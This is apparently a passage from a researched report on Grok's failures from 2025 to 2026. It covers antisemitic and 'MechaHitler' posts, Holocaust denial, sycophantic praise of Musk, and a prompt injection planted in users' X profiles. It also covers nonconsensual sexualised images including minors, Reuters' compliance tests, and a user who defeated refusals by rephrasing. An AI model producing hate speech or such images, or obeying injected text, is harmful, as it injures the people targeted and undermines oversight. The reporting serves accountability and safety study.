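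On Tuesday 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic abuse. It identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", an antisemitic catchphrase. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* found what appeared to be the source video on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the floods. Far-right users were delighted. When one of them asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok recommended Hitler, and it later said he would use camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

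xAI reacted within the day. It deleted several of the posts, as CBS News reported, removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and stopped Grok from giving text answers. Its account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter. By then the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". An Associated Press story carried by UNB says that xAI took the posts down after receiving complaints. xAI would surely have objected to the posts anyway, so the complaints probably mattered more for speed than for the decision itself.

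On 9 July, Musk first attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This explanation resembles Microsoft's first response to Tay, and it covers only some of the posts. It fits the exchange about historical figures, where the user plainly wanted to hear Hitler's name, much better than it fits the surname remark.

Late on Friday 11 July, xAI published an apology and a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds Grok on X had brought back instructions that the company had stopped using. They were live for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. This agrees with NPR's observation that Grok seemed to stop answering in text that afternoon.

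xAI said it had found the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions in turn and seeing whether the behaviour stops. It named three. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Together, xAI wrote, these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever leanings the thread already showed, including hate speech.

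This mechanism is plausible because Sydney's quarrels built on the preceding conversation in much the same way. An instruction to match a thread's tone makes a chatbot more likely to do this, and threads on X can contain anything.

### Was a discarded instruction to blame, or a current one?

NPR and PolitiFact had already traced the posts to a different cause, the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's published prompt. Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the journalism institute Poynter, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how AI systems respond.

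Both the timing and later events favour xAI's account. The published line had been in the prompt since the weekend, but the problem peaked on Tuesday, after the overnight update. xAI removed the line that day, yet The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that after the apology, the revised prompts again encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that empirical evidence supported them. No second wave of Hitler praise followed. The comparison is imperfect because xAI had meanwhile replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 and changed other instructions. Still, the published line probably wasn't enough to cause the outburst by itself. State of Digital Publishing notes that, unlike the instruction in May, the line did not explicitly direct Grok to produce anything hateful.

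The two explanations are closer than they first appear, however. Telling Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct is nearly the same as telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI says an old version of its policy slipped back in by accident, while the reporters blame the current version. Either way, xAI had been trying to make Grok less wary of giving offence, and calling the old lines deprecated code makes this sound more like a technical accident than it was. We also have only xAI's word for what the ablations found.

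xAI's weakest claim is that the fault lay in the prompt and not in the underlying model. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Grok had to get that material from somewhere, either from the thread or from its training, and Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. In his view, the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. A model with a firm habit of refusing to praise Hitler should not lose it because someone tells it to sound human and match the mood. The instructions may have been the trigger, but the model was easy to set off.

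Most of xAI's fixes were changes to Grok's instructions. The company said it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", but didn't explain what the refactoring involved. It also revised the prompt to tell Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it. On 15 July, xAI announced more prompt changes, this time for Grok 4, which had been searching for what Musk or xAI had said on a subject when users asked for its opinion. Willison (2025) found the new line on GitHub, which requires answers to come from Grok's independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI also told Grok not to look itself up on the web, where it had been finding the MechaHitler story. The Decoder reported that xAI also intended to correct the habit of consulting Musk's views in the model itself,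 which amounts to an admission that the prompt was not the whole cause of that habit.

### How the safeguards promised in May performed

xAI did publish Grok's prompts, and publication produced a warning. The Verge, a technology news site, reported on 7 July that xAI had updated Grok to be more politically incorrect. That was a day before the worst posts. xAI removed the line only after they had appeared, so a reader of the published prompt could see the risk, but the company did not act on it.

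Publishing Grok's prompt on GitHub was less useful for catching the lines that xAI eventually blamed. Those lines entered through another part of the code, and reporters who quoted the published prompt on 8, 9 and 10 July quoted different ones. The published prompt seems not to have included everything Grok was receiving. If so, outsiders who inspected it could not have seen the lines xAI blamed.

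xAI had also promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. It did not explain in its apology whether anyone had reviewed the update of 7 July. A review of edits to the prompt file might not have covered an update elsewhere that happened to pull in old instructions. The weekend's changes are a different matter, since Musk had advertised them in advance. A review process is meant to catch a rogue employee. It cannot do much about a line that the head of the company wants.

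xAI said it observed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. But the instructions stayed live until about 3 p.m., so Grok kept running for at least three hours after xAI knew that something was wrong. xAI did not specify whether its own monitoring had detected the responses or staff had seen the screenshots being shared. xAI also announced that it would now ban hate speech before Grok posted, which suggests that any earlier filter had been weak or absent. PolitiFact asked what steps the company was taking to address hate speech and got no reply.

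### What Devin Kim alleges about safety work at xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, has since given a much less flattering account of the company from the inside. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court, accusing them of firing him in retaliation for his safety warnings. No court has tested the allegations in his lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

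Kim alleges that in June 2025 he and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. He says early results showed biases that only better training could correct, and that he warned his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to Kim, Ba resisted adding guardrails to the upcoming Grok 4 and once told him and others that "AI safety is useless". Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing but Ba did not provide it.

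Kim also disputes xAI's explanation of the July posts. He says they resulted from "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a bias in the Grok 4 models that xAI had chosen not to fix at the source. This would support the reporters' view that deliberate policy caused the posts. But Kim does not explain how he knows what the instructions were for, and PolitiFact attributes the posts to Grok 3, which xAI did not replace until the next day.

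Kim says that after the scandal he moved full-time to the safety team and confirmed that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of how xAI had trained it. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, copied to Ba, and later presented the findings to Musk. Ba dismissed him on 15 September, the week he was due to demonstrate the work to the company's leaders. Kim alleges that most of the safety team then left.

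As a plaintiff, Kim has reasons to make xAI look bad, and he now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on these issues. But his account names dates, people and at least one document, which xAI could easily contradict if he had invented them. If he is right, staff had measured part of the problem before July and the company took little notice, much as Microsoft took little notice of the complaints of November 2022. xAI would then have done more serious safety work for about ten weeks after the outcry, from 8 July until he lost his job. Kim says the outcry persuaded him that the work was urgent, but he does not claim that it persuaded xAI to invest in safety.

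### An outside test after the July fixes

While Kim was writing his report, the ADL was testing Grok from outside. Between August and October 2025, after the July repairs, its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with Grok and five other leading models. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes the tests, which covered 37 topics within anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, requests to summarise documents, and images. They imitated ordinary users rather than people trying to bypass the models' safeguards, and human and AI evaluators judged the replies.

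Grok came last with 21 points out of 100. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the other scores: 80 for Anthropic's Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini and 31 for Meta's Llama.

According to Gizmodo, the ADL scored whether a model detected harmful or false theories and educated the user against them. Grok could therefore fail without praising Hitler, for example by giving a bland summary of an antisemitic pamphlet. The total also includes a category for anti-Zionism, and some people will disagree with the ADL about when opposition to Zionism becomes bias. Because the ADL did not run the same test before July, we cannot tell how xAI's repairs affected Grok's score of 21. The test does show that several months after the scandal, Grok was much worse than its competitors at recognising this kind of material.

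The differences between formats are more informative than the total. Gizmodo reported that Grok largely passed the survey part. On average, all six models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, where some models supplied arguments for hateful theories without hinting that anything was wrong. Summarizing a document is closer to Grok's situation in a hostile thread on X, because the model has to work with a claim without being asked directly what it thinks of it. A developer who tested its repairs only by asking Grok about the Holocaust would probably have concluded too soon that they had worked.

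### Holocaust denial and praise of Musk in November 2025

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Adamson (2025) of the Associated Press also reported that Grok had listed Jewish public figures, and that the Auschwitz Memorial had highlighted the exchange. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’* reported that the comments were still visible on Wednesday evening, after a million views. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that it had added them to an existing investigation of X.

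Grok later posted that its answer had been false and that the post was gone. X offered no explanation. That Friday, the Associated Press asked Grok questions about Auschwitz and got accurate answers. This is mildly reassuring at best, since Grok might well have answered them correctly a week earlier.

Grok had shown the same fault in May, when it doubted the number of Holocaust victims. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change and said it had dealt with the problem. In November, Grok produced a worse version, and this time xAI did not report finding any unauthorised instruction. The more likely cause in November, and perhaps part of the cause in May, is something the model had learned. French authorities investigated the matter and searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, by which time the investigation also covered Grok's sexualised images, DW reported.

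The same month, Grok began flattering Musk. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* collected examples. Grok called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and said he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompting, meaning questions worded to trick a model into saying something it was not built to say. But The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the questions were open-ended and that Grok seemed to produce the praise without being led to it.

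xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, and by the Friday Grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people, according to Moore of the British radio station LBC. This looks like a topic block of the sort that Microsoft had used for Zo. It ended the joke quickly and left the cause unexplained. In July, xAI had told Grok not to take its opinions from Musk. The new fault was slightly different, as Grok was now admiring Musk rather than borrowing his views, but it suggests that the model's peculiar deference to its owner had survived a change of prompt.

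### The posts about Musk in August 2026

By August 2026 the problem had reversed, and users got Grok to post that Musk watched child sexual abuse material, a claim with no evidence behind it, and then to call for his killing. Сизов, summarising a report in the magazine Futurism, explains that the users had put the provocative statements in their own X profiles, which Grok then repeated. Asked about this, Grok called it a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a chatbot reads. That explanation fits the reports, but it did not come from xAI, and Сизов mentions no statement from the company.

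The episode is awkward for xAI, which said in its July 2025 apology that Grok had been too susceptible to what users wrote on X and that the company had rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse. Thirteen months later, Grok was again repeating what users wrote on X, this time from a different part of the page. Tay's repeat function had embarrassed Microsoft in nearly the same way ten years earlier.

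Musk has not been able to make Grok reliably loyal to him either, though few people outside xAI would call that a fault. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported in November that Grok had criticised him over his friendly dealings with an X user.

| Episode | What Grok did | Cause given by xAI or its staff | Visible fix | Time to next text fault |
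|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignored sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the prompt without asking | Deleted the instruction | 80 days |
| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies; doubted the Holocaust death toll | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Promised published prompts, review and monitoring | 54 days |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler; called itself "MechaHitler" | First users' prompts, then deprecated instructions | Shut off text replies; deleted posts; rewrote the prompt; announced a ban on hate speech before posting | About four months |
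| November 2025 | Denied in French that the Auschwitz gas chambers were for murder | None | Grok posted a correction and said the post was gone | Same month |
| November 2025 | Praised Musk extravagantly | Adversarial prompting by users | Deleted posts; apparently blocked comparisons | About nine months |
| August 2026 | Made false accusations against Musk and called for his killing | None reported; Grok blamed prompt injection | None reported | None known by early December 2026 |

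The intervals between reported episodes of extremist posts have grown longer since July 2025, which could mean that xAI has improved its models or filters. But the nine months without a reported episode include the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, when reporters and regulators were looking at its pictures and had less reason to test its text. There have been so few episodes that a single unnoticed one would change this pattern.

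The cause of a behaviour is a better guide than its date to whether it will return. In February, and again in May with the "white genocide" replies, someone at xAI had inserted a specific instruction. Removing each instruction ended the behaviour it caused, and there are no reports of either behaviour returning. But Grok's Holocaust denial and its repetition of users' words both came back in new forms, after fixes that, as far as outsiders can tell, were mainly new instructions and deleted posts.

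## Who answered for Grok's sexualised images?

Grok's pictures became a bigger scandal than anything it had written, even as its text was causing less trouble. Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025, and in late December the requests became a craze on X. Some of the people in the photographs were children. A stranger would reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to show her in a bikini. Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where she and everyone else could see it.

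AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made roughly three million sexualised images in late December and early January. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) treats the 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse material. That goes further than the estimate, because whether a picture is illegal depends on more than how old the person looks.

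On Friday 2 January, Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes for Grok to edit photos to show people in bikinis, DW reported, and French ministers referred Grok's sexualised images to prosecutors. xAI had still given the press only its automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

### An apology written to order

The first apparent response from the company came from Grok, after an X user told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok produced a letter, signed with its own name, expressing regret for a sexualised image of two young girls that it had posted on 28 December. The letter called this "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

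Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* prints this letter of apology beside Grok's response to a request for "a defiant non-apology". In that response, Grok wrote "It's just pixels" and suggested that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character.

There is no sign that anyone at xAI wrote or approved either letter, so there is no more reason to treat the first as xAI's position than the second. A language model asked for an apology will write what apologies usually contain, including an assurance that somebody is looking into the problem, whether or not anybody is.

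Many news outlets nevertheless reported Grok's text as an admission. Molloy (2026) collected the headlines in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Newsweek's began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes", and Reuters' began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images". The Reuters headline drew on a different reply, which Grok generated on 2 January when users asked about the pictures. It stated that "lapses in safeguards" were being "urgently" fixed. TRT World's *Grok under fire after safeguards fail to block sexualised images of minors* (2026) described Grok as "acknowledging failures". Four days after the 2 January reply, WIRED found that Grok had posted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes.

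Molloy complains that readers who see "Grok says" in a headline will think someone at xAI has found the problem and is dealing with it. In her view, the chatbot then gets the blame and nobody questions the executives. She thought reporters should have led with the fact that xAI had answered questions about sexualised pictures of children by calling the press liars. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compared quoting Grok in this way to quoting headlines from a Google search as Google's official response to a scandal.

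Lorenz also printed a defence of the reporters from Casey Newton, a technology journalist. He said he had some sympathy for people who had asked the company for comment, got an insult back, and concluded that "the only response we have is this Grok reply". The reporters had another excuse, which Newton did not mention, because Grok's account had carried a real announcement in July 2025 about what xAI was doing to stop the hate speech. Readers of the account therefore could not always tell company statements from generated text.

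But Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that an xAI employee, Parsa Tajik, had already thanked a user for flagging the problem and written that the team was "looking into further tightening" the guardrails. The text about lapses echoed his post. Tajik's reply wasn't really a corporate statement either, but a person at xAI had written it and could be asked what he meant. Molloy therefore slightly overstated the case in writing that no one at xAI had said anything.

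Neither critic had evidence of how readers interpreted the headlines. Officials, at least, knew whom to approach. France complained about X the same day Grok's text about lapses appeared, and the British regulator Ofcom contacted the company three days later.

### Musk and X blame the users

X's safety account finally said on Saturday 3 January that X removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible. It added that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked and no plan to change it.

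The wording followed a post by Musk. According to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), he was replying to the X user DogeDesigner, who had defended Grok by writing, "A pen doesn't decide what gets written."

Musk and X were right that every one of these pictures began with a person asking for it, and many of those people knew they were humiliating someone. Punishing them is reasonable. But Grok differs from a pen because it draws the picture itself and publishes it from its own account. A test that Reuters reporters ran later in January also undermines the comparison. They gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that all three declined to produce any images. The same people were asking each time, so the difference lay in what the developers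 had built.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This fits Devin Kim's allegation that xAI neglected safety work.

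### What prompted the January restrictions

Ofcom (2026) states that it contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave the company until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X and xAI both answered on the Friday, and X introduced its subscription requirement for Grok's images the same day. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, also said that day he wanted all options on the table, including banning X.

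By then the outcry had lasted more than a week. xAI may have needed that time to prepare a change, and Tajik's post suggests that somebody was working on one. But charging for a feature is easy, and free users could still get the same edits through a separate button on X. xAI seems to have introduced the charge quickly because it needed something to report to Ofcom.

Official pressure increased considerably over the next five days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. Later that day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the European Commission had commented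 on the "additional measures X is taking" before X published its statement, so X had probably told the regulator before it told its users.

Nobody at xAI has said which of these pressures mattered most. In its statement, X referred to "zero tolerance" for such content, but The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* noted that Musk had repeatedly mocked the matter. The strongest evidence of what changed the company's behaviour comes from Apple, which controls what iPhone users can install.

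Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Apple replied on 30 January in a letter that NBC News later obtained and that 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes at length. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised X app but rejected the revised Grok app, warning that it could remove Grok from the store unless xAI did more. Apple approved Grok after xAI made further changes.

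Apple had reason to present itself as firm, because the senators had warned it against "turning a blind eye" in the letter that Senator Ron Wyden published. The press accounts don't date the individual rejections, so we can't match them to the restrictions of 9 and 14 January. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* plausibly suggests that the rejections explain why xAI announced its changes in such an odd series. Even so, Apple's letter describes a specific demand, an inadequate fix, a threat and a better fix. Nothing comparable is public about Microsoft's decisions on Tay or Sydney.

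NBC reported that Apple contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage of the scandal. Ofcom cited "widespread reports" as the reason for its investigation. Formal complaints alone might not have prompted action, since Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said it had received only a small number of reports, up from almost none to several in a couple of weeks. The outcry therefore probably mattered, mainly because it alerted organisations that could fine xAI's platform, block it or remove its apps. None of those organisations addressed its demands to Grok, and xAI had left the tool running through the first week of public anger.

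### Tests after the restrictions

X's new rules applied to what Grok posted in public. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, tested the chatbot itself. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not for nudity or sex acts. They made up stories in which the person shown had not consented.

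Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the pictures would be used to degrade that person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the rounds, and the company did not answer when asked. With samples this small, the drop could well be chance.

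Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across the two rounds, but it said the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no response, showed a generic error or made a picture of somebody else. Some of these failures may have been safeguards working silently, and others may have been ordinary malfunctions.

Apple had approved the Grok app by 30 January, two days after Reuters finished its second round of tests, but the exact date is not public. If Apple approved the app before the tests, the reporters may have used a version of Grok that Apple does not review. Apple described the app as "substantially improved", which could also be true of an app that still complied two times out of three.

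Later checks still found sexualised images made with Grok. In April, NBC News documented dozens made without consent over the preceding month. It reported that the volume was well below January's, but that some users had got around the restrictions by asking for towels, sports bras or tight costumes instead of bikinis. By then xAI had also limited image-making in the standalone app and website to paying customers. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a review of hundreds of public links to Grok creations, dozens of which led to sexualised images or videos. The links were undated, so some of the material may have predated the restrictions, although users had shared some of it on X within days of the review.

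Of the sources here, only Reuters gives the rate at which Grok complied with requests. NBC and WIRED searched for examples, and those they found show that the fault persisted but not how often an ordinary request would succeed. Ofcom announced that it would audit X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, but its October update gives no results.

### Where the investigations and lawsuits stand

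Ofcom has had to apply a law written mainly for social networks. The law firm Katten explains that an AI-generated picture posted on such a network counts as user content, just like a picture made by a person. Some chatbots that interact with one user at a time fall outside the law. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that on 3 February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, which left X as the only target.

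The January repairs were also most thorough on X's public feed and weakest in the private chatbot. xAI may have been trying to limit its legal exposure, or it may simply have fixed the pictures that everyone could see. Either would produce the same pattern and give little protection to people whose pictures were altered in private.

Ofcom narrowed its inquiry in October to X's duties on illegal content, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found separate gaps in how X kept pornography from children, which X closed once Ofcom raised them. The main investigation has produced no finding eleven months after it opened. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

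| Who acted | What they did in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| France | Ministers referred the images to prosecutors on 2 January; investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Open in July; Musk did not attend a hearing on 20 April |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Lifted the block on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Lifted the block on 23 January |
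| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January |
| Ofcom (Britain) | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Open, with a narrower scope since 14 October |
| California's attorney general | Announced an investigation on 14 January; ordered X and Grok to stop on 16 January | Investigation "very much underway" in early February |
| Ashley St. Clair | Sued xAI in New York on 15 January | No judgment known |
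| 35 US state attorneys general | Wrote to xAI on 23 January asking it to prevent such images | No joint lawsuit known |
| European Commission | Announced an investigation into X on 26 January | Undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle |
| City of Baltimore | Sued xAI in March under consumer protection law | Pending in July |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | Sued in London in June over fake images of her | Pending in July |
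| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigated Grok's image tool | Found on 11 June that it had broken privacy law |

The three countries that blocked Grok got promises within weeks and then restored access. No regulator has reached a decision nearly that fast. Malaysia lifted its block four days before Reuters began its second round of tests. But the reporters were in Britain and the United States, and X's restrictions varied by country, so the results don't establish what Grok would have done for a user in Malaysia.

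St. Clair's complaint states that she asked publicly and privately for the images of her to be removed and that xAI did not take them down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In July, plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined a class action over images of children. They alleged that the company had not given the authorities enough information about a suspected perpetrator (Michigan Public, 2026).

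The EU has banned AI tools for making nude pictures of people without their consent, and the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

### xAI sues one of its users

On 14 July 2026 xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, took the argument it had made in January to court by suing Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company accuses him of breaking its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images of adults and children. It wants damages and an order barring him from its services. Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, calls the lawsuit one of the first that a technology company has brought against a user over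 explicit AI content.

According to the complaint, Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and, when Grok refused his prompts, kept altering them until he got what he wanted. If that is true, he bears a great deal of blame. But The Next Web observes that xAI's version of events also moves responsibility from the system to the user, while courts in London and Baltimore are considering whether the company should answer for what Grok makes. The complaint is also a little awkward for xAI because it describes safeguards that a man could defeat by rephrasing his request. The Reuters reporters, who asked for milder pictures, mostly got them without rephrasing.

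xAI also claims that Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". The company that had dismissed the coverage as lies was now asking a court to make a user pay for the consequences.

The complaint contains the best available sign that xAI has changed its own conduct. The company says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Molloy, citing Business Insider, wrote that the centre had received no reports from xAI in 2024. The new figures are xAI's own, and a rise in reports can reflect more abuse as well as better detection. But the rise from none to tens of thousands means that xAI now has people or software finding this material and reporting it.

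## Do people who blame the chatbot blame the company less?

When xAI sued one of its users, it asked a court to move blame away from the company. A chatbot might have the same effect by giving people something else to be angry at. Someone who has just berated Grok may be less angry at xAI, or may be furious with both. Researchers have tested this mostly with vignettes, in which participants read a short invented story about an AI system that causes harm and then decide who was at fault. The results depend a good deal on the format in which participants had to answer.

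### Dividing blame and rating it

In a fixed-sum allocation, participants divide 100% of the blame among the parties, so blaming one party more means blaming the others less. In an independent rating, they score each party separately and can blame all of them heavily.

When a survey asks people to divide 100% of the blame between a chatbot and its company, the company's share can fall even if people blame it as much as before. Suppose a woman reads about a chatbot that insulted a customer, and she rates the company's fault at 8 out of 10 and the chatbot's at 2. She then reads a version in which the chatbot has a name and a personality, and she raises its score to 4 but leaves the company's at 8. If she had been asked to divide 100% in the same proportions, the company's share would have fallen from 80% to 67%, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that she blamed the company less.

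The same arithmetic affects correlations. When two parties split a fixed total, their shares always correlate at −1, whatever participants think. With k parties whose shares vary equally and are linked only by the fixed total, the correlation between any two shares is −1/(k−1), which is −0.5 for three parties and −0.33 for four. A negative correlation in such data is interesting only if it is stronger than the fixed total alone would produce.

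Independent ratings can mislead in the opposite direction. An angry participant may blame everyone more, which raises the ratings for both the AI and the company and hides a real shift of blame between them. Many participants may also already give the company the maximum rating, so they can't rate it any higher.

Which method is more useful depends on the kind of pressure. A jury divides a fixed amount of compensation, and an editor choosing the subject of a headline has a similar limit, but anger has no fixed total. When a customer cancels a subscription, the company loses the whole fee, even if she thinks it was only 60% at fault.

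### When the AI seems to have a mind

People find it easier to blame something they believe can plan, intend and feel. Companies often encourage that belief by giving chatbots names and personalities, as Microsoft did with Tay. So anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to a machine, is an obvious way for blame to shift from a company to its chatbot.

Joo tested this in three studies for *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*. The studies ran in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used both ways of measuring blame. In the first, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one story, a photo service's AI labelled a man's Black friends as gorillas. In others, an AI showed violent videos to children or put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated the AI's ability to plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so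 on, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

Each point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and just under 3 points less for the company. The format meant that when the AI's share rose, another share had to fall, but it didn't require the company's share to account for about three quarters of the change. Joo found no significant fall for the programmer or the government. Perhaps people see the company and its AI as alternatives when they assign responsibility, but don't see the programmer and the AI that way. Or perhaps the company had a large share to lose. The study was correlational, and people who see minds in machines may judge companies differently from other people.

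In the second study, Joo varied how human the AI in the stories seemed. Some of the 163 participants read that the AI in charge of vaccines was called Tay, like Microsoft's bot, and was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog, and whose favourite film was *Star Wars*. Others read about an AI with no name or hobbies. This time, participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI about two thirds of a point more, but they did not blame the company less. Their blame for the other parties was also slightly higher, though not by enough to rule out chance.

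In Joo's third study, 101 people read about a video company whose AI had shown violent cartoons to a three-year-old, and they again divided up 100% of the responsibility. For some of them, the AI was described as Tony, a fun-loving guy who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Tony got a larger share of the responsibility than the nameless AI did, and his company got a smaller one. Both results are weak. They passed the usual threshold of statistical significance only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, instead of ordinary two-tailed tests.

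Joo suggests that separate ratings may have made it harder for participants to distinguish the parties' roles. A simpler explanation is that when participants divided a fixed total of blame, giving more to the AI meant giving less to someone else. Separate ratings didn't force that trade-off, so the company's blame could stay the same. Joo also mentions that an earlier study by Dong and Bocian found a similar discrepancy between the two kinds of measure, and advises caution. Even where the company's share fell, it still received more blame than the AI.

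Mello and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger relationship in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. They had 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant doing good and bad things. The assistant was very humanlike, slightly humanlike or not humanlike at all, and participants blamed the more humanlike versions more. Participants who gave the AI more responsibility gave the company that created it less, with a correlation of −0.68. Mello and colleagues call this strong evidence that responsibility moves from the company to the AI.

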